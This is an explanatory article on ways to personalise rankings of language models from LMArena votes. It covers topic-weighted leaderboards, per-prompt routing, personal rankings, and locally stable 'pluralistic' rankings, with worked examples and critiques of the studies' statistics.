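The researchers built an interface in which users choose categories and set a weight for each. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes on writing and 45% on coding, while another wins 50% and 65%. With equal weights, the second model leads by 57.5% to 52.5%. If a user gives writing three times the weight of coding, the first leads by about 56% to 54%. Users can also read the prompts behind a result to check whether a category contains the kind of request they have in mind.

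Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the interface. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot. Several removed irrelevant topics from broad categories. One participant disregarded a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because the sample was small. The study shows that experienced users can question a ranking sensibly, but it didn't test whether the models they chose worked better for them. The researchers warn that users may pick weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

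Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from 2025, ranks models separately for each prompt. It trains a language model on LMArena votes to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every model on the leaderboard. A system can then use these scores to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. In January 2025, such a router took first place on the LMArena leaderboard. This result is stronger evidence than the case study of the User-centric Subjective Leaderboard, because the router earned its rank through new votes from people.

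Both methods use only the topic or the prompt, and no other information about the reader. If Ana and Ben both ask for a scene with the lamia, they get the same ranking, based on everyone's votes on similar requests. These methods can account for a model being better at poetry than at code, but not for two readers wanting different poems.

### A ranking for each person, or a few to share

The obvious way to account for a user's preferences is to rank models by that user's own votes. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking* for 115 LMArena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They compared each personal ranking with the global one, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.43 when they calculated the personal rankings with Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the global ranking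 is misleading for many users.

The gap between these two figures is a reason for doubt, because both methods used the same votes. If people's votes had no relation to the global ranking, the Elo figure should also have been near zero. The users had written 59 different prompts on average, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so even people with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. The researchers could measure how different by simulating users who all share the global preferences and cast as many votes as the real users did.

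Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and writing style of each user's prompts. For Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average for every user. This is promising because it would spare new users from voting, but the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the model's design.

Moondra and colleagues propose a compromise in which a small set of rankings serves everyone. They fitted 389 rankings to different languages, tasks and combinations of the two, then searched for the smallest set that covered most votes. A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the winning model a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

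The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with large gaps between its scores, combined with its exact reverse, could cover nearly every vote without any information about the voters. High coverage therefore doesn't show that people fall into five groups. Ana would also need to know which of the five rankings matched her preferences before choosing a model.

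### Two populations with the same votes

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a single ranking and change how it treats groups. They begin with six models, a to f, and two imaginary populations. In Population 1, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Population 2 consists of ten groups of equal size:

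| Group | Ranking | Group | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c f d e | 6 | a d e f c b |
| 2 | c b d f e a | 7 | a d e f b c |
| 3 | c d a f b e | 8 | b c e f a d |
| 4 | a e b f d c | 9 | b c e f d a |
| 5 | b e d f a c | 10 | a c d f e b |

In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every comparison. For example, six of the ten groups in Population 2 (1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10) prefer a to b. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f for both populations.

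Suppose everyone tries the top three models. In Population 2, everyone finds their favourite, which is model a for 50% of people, b for 30% and c for 20%. In Population 1, 40% of people find only the three models they like least. Moving f up to third place would help them, but in Population 2 the same change would replace the favourite of 20% of people with a model that everyone ranks fourth.

If each person votes only once, the votes can't show whether a leaderboard's users are Population 1 or Population 2, no matter how many people vote. Two votes from each person could, because in Population 1 everyone who prefers b to a also prefers f to e, but in Population 2 only a quarter of those who prefer b to a do.

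### Local stability

To define fair treatment of groups, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition from research on electing committees. The top k models are *locally stable* if, for every model x outside the top k,

share of people who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k.

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every value of k. In Population 1, the top three of the Bradley–Terry ranking fail the test because 40% of people prefer f to a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit. The top two pass because the limit for two is 50%. The ranking a, b, f, c, d, e would be locally stable.

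Local stability protects larger groups higher in the ranking. If a group of 40% agrees on a favourite, the top three must include a model it likes at least as much, while a group of 10% is only guaranteed such a model in the top 11. The group-size threshold for the top model alone is 100%, so local stability doesn't protect people who only try the first-ranked model.

### Building a stable ranking

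The algorithm needs several comparisons from each person, and it chooses which models to show according to earlier votes. To build a shortlist of k models, it works in rounds:

1. It constructs a lottery over possible small sets of models, designed so that no model outside the drawn set is likely to attract too many people.
2. From the sets in the lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest people unsatisfied. A person counts as satisfied if their favourite in this set is at least as good as their favourite in roughly a quarter of the lottery's draws.
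3. It adds the set to the shortlist, puts the satisfied people aside, and repeats the process for everyone else with about half as many places to fill.

The algorithm builds shortlists of increasing size, such as one, two, four and eight models, and joins them in that order to form a ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues also tested a simpler version that adds one model at a time for the people still unsatisfied. In Population 1, it might start with model a, which satisfies the 60%, and then add model f for the rest.

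They prove that with enough users, the shortlist comes within a factor of about 16 of local stability, meaning that at most about 16/k of people would prefer any one excluded model to the whole shortlist. Joining the shortlists into a ranking multiplies the factor by four, which raises the limit to about 64/k. That is below 100% only when k exceeds 64, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for the top ten. The simpler version has no comparable guarantee. The case for using either method therefore depends on how it performs in tests.

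### Results on simulated LMArena users

The algorithm has to choose its own comparisons, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on old LMArena votes. Instead, they used the votes to create simulated users. They fitted a ranking of 20 leading models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose preferences varied around these rankings.

With little scatter, the Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With moderate scatter, it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of scatter it didn't fail, because no large group agreed on a favourite. Both versions of the new method were stable at every position in all three conditions.

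The published rankings suggest that the violations arose because the Bradley–Terry ranking put a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro sixth. This model was the favourite in the two largest categories, which made up 30% of the simulated population. A group of 30% is below the limit for the top three (33%) but above the limits for the top four (25%) and the top five (20%), which matches the violations with little scatter. The new methods put the preview second or third.

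These users would not have lost much, though. Their second choice was the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in one category and a version of GPT-4o in the other, and the Bradley–Terry ranking put these models first and second, respectively. Local stability treats a missing favourite the same way whether the next-best model is nearly as good or useless, so a violation doesn't show how much a group has lost.

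The simulation also assumes that each person has one fixed ranking, taken from a single category. A real user may prefer one model for code and another for poems. Haghtalab and colleagues leave prompt-dependent preferences to future research.

### What each approach needs to know

Readers who use a ranking based on a criterion or topic have to say what they want, but they don't have to vote. The User-centric Subjective Leaderboard can serve someone with a very rare taste, even if nobody else shares it. This kind of ranking can fail people who can't put their taste into words, or whose stated criterion doesn't match their choices. They may not notice, because they have little reason to look further down a ranking presented as personal.

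Readers can use a stable ranking without giving any input, but producing one takes a lot of voting. In one simulated run, the main version of the algorithm sampled 39,080 people and needed a median of 24 comparisons per person. The simpler version sampled 74,150 people, with a median of five. In the LMArena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted 25 times or more. Five votes per person is more realistic, but LMArena would still have to link each person's votes and rely on those votes being consistent.

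Stable rankings can fail small groups, because on a leaderboard of 20 models, a group that makes up less than 5% of users isn't guaranteed a position for a model it prefers. Members of larger groups still have to work out which model suits them. In Population 1, the 40% would find f in third place, but the ranking wouldn't show that they should skip a and b.

The two approaches could work together. A leaderboard could use local stability to choose a shortlist of perhaps five models, so that no large group is left without a reasonable option. Ana could then filter the shortlist by topic and try the remaining models on a few of her prompts, with their names hidden. Her votes would be too few to rank 20 models but might be enough to choose between two or three.
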